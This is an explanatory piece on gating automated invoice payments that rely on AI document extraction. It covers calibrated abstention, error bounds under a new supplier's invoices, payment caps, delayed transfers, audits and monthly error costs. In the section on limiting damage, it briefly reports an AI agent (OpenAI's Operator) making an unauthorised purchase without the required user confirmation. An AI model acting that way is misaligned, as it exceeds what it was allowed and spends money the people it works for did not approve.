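*Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a September 2026 test by the Singaporean bank OCBC in which Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite extracted values from invoices and advertising orders. The test measured how many values the system could approve automatically while keeping the error rate among the approved values at or below 10%.

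The models' stated confidence cleared only 0.1% to 7.0% of values. A combined score cleared 49% to 72%, using image quality, the value's position on the page compared with similar documents, validity checks and agreement between the two models. Arithmetic and other rules added little in these collections because most wrong values were plausible and well formed.

On the real invoices, the system approved 49% of values at the 10% target and 28% at a 5% target. The invented company does far better, paying 85% of invoices automatically with 0.1% wrong. The real results are worse mainly because the models were much less accurate to begin with, getting only about half of the values on these invoices right.

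Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives a formula for how much of this abstention was unavoidable. If a system's error rate is μ and the accepted answers must have an error rate of at most α, the share it sends away must be at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

Gemini got 46% of the values on real invoices wrong. Even with a perfect confidence score, it would have had to send away at least 40% of the values to bring the error among the rest down to the 10% target. That left at most 60% to approve, and it approved 43% without the second model's help. With a perfect score, the invented company would have to send away about 10 invoices a month after the gate, but it sends 940 because its score doesn't perfectly separate wrong invoices from correct ones.

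### A new supplier

Suppose 1,000 of the company's 10,000 monthly invoices start coming from a builder whose invoices show a total and, below it, the amount due after any deposit. On the 5% of these invoices that deduct a deposit, the model reads the total instead of the amount due. The confidence score is high because the print is clear, and the line items add up to the total, so the gate passes it.

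The system now accepts 50 wrong totals from the builder and about nine from everyone else. The error rate is 0.59%, almost six times the target, although the software has not changed. The guarantee no longer applies because the calibration set contained no invoices of this kind. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the possible error grows with the difference between the calibration data and the new cases. In the worst case, the system would misread every new invoice and the rate would be about 10%.

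They also offer a correction that gives some calibration invoices more weight. It works when familiar suppliers send a larger share of the invoices than before, but not for new suppliers, because they have no calibration invoices to reweight. Kotte moved thresholds from one dataset to another in 16 cases where the error rate on the new data was above the target. In 14 of them, the error rate among accepted answers was also above the target.

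Jin and colleagues consider new templates a mild problem because unfamiliar layouts get low confidence scores and go to people. That would help at first, but they also note that a layout becomes familiar after a few documents. The builder's first few invoices may well include no deposit, so the confidence score could rise before the first difficult invoice arrives.

The range method can include this uncertainty. Tunctürk and colleagues weight each kind of input by its share of all inputs and allow that share to vary. If invoices like the builder's made up 5% to 20% of the total, the error rate would be between 0.35% and 1.1%.

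### Limiting the damage

Some errors will get through, so the company also has to limit what each one can cost. Rabanser and colleagues define the risk from an AI agent's violations as their probability multiplied by their average severity. They keep this figure out of their overall reliability score because a rare disaster may barely change an average.

A payment cap limits the severity of an error. If the system can't pay more than $10,000 without a person's approval, it will hold a $12,500 payment caused by a misplaced decimal point in a $1,250 invoice. A cap relative to the purchase order, such as 5% above the ordered amount, would catch smaller errors too. Separate software should enforce the cap, because an AI agent may not follow its own limits. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's Operator agent made an unauthorised purchase without the required user confirmation.

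Many invoices aren't due for weeks, so the system can approve an invoice at once but hold the bank transfer until shortly before the due date. Until then, anyone who finds a mistake can cancel the payment. After the transfer, the company depends on the supplier to return the money, though it can often deduct an overpayment from the next invoice.

To undo a whole group of errors, the company needs to know which invoices they affected, so it should keep each page image with the reading, the software version and the reason for approval. When someone notices the builder's deposits, staff can list every affected invoice and correct the accounts. Xerox had no similar list of the customers who needed its scanner patch.

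Small random audits are slow to reveal a change in the error rate. If staff check 300 automatic payments a month, they have a 26% chance of finding at least one wrong total at the normal error rate of 0.1%, and an 83% chance once the builder's invoices have raised the rate to 0.59%, so finding one error is weak evidence of a new problem. Checking 100 of the builder's invoices would cost $500 and have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one error. Audits should therefore concentrate on new suppliers and recently changed software, with a smaller random sample from everything else.

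### The remaining errors and their cost

With the gate and the third threshold in place, and before the builder arrives, the company can expect these errors each month:

| Error | Invoices | Cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong total, paid automatically | 10 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Wrong total, missed by a reviewer | 4 | $1,000 | $4,000 |
| Wrong purchase order | 10 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
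| Wrong account | 20 | $25 | $500 |
| All errors | 44 | | $24,500 |

By these estimates, at most 0.44% of invoices are wrong. The payment program could cause as many as 10 more wrong invoices, since 3,000 clean tests can't rule that out. If the delay lets the company recover half of the money lost to wrong totals and purchase orders, the monthly loss falls to $12,500. Reviews and audits cost about $9,500. Without the gate, the threshold or the delay, the loss would be about $210,000.

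Recovering half the money also halves the average cost of a wrong total to $500. Sending 940 invoices to people is then no longer the cheapest choice, because preventing the last five errors costs $660 each. The company might still keep the 0.1% target for the sake of its suppliers or auditors.

The 90% catch rate is a doubtful assumption, but the company can test it with more misread invoices. The assumption most likely to fail is that next month's invoices will resemble the ones in the calibration set, because a new supplier can arrive the day after any test. The builder alone would add about $49,000 a month before any recovery, twice as much as all the other errors together. People should therefore check the first 100 or so invoices from every new supplier, however high the system's confidence score. Even if all 100 are right, the supplier's error rate could be as high as 3%.
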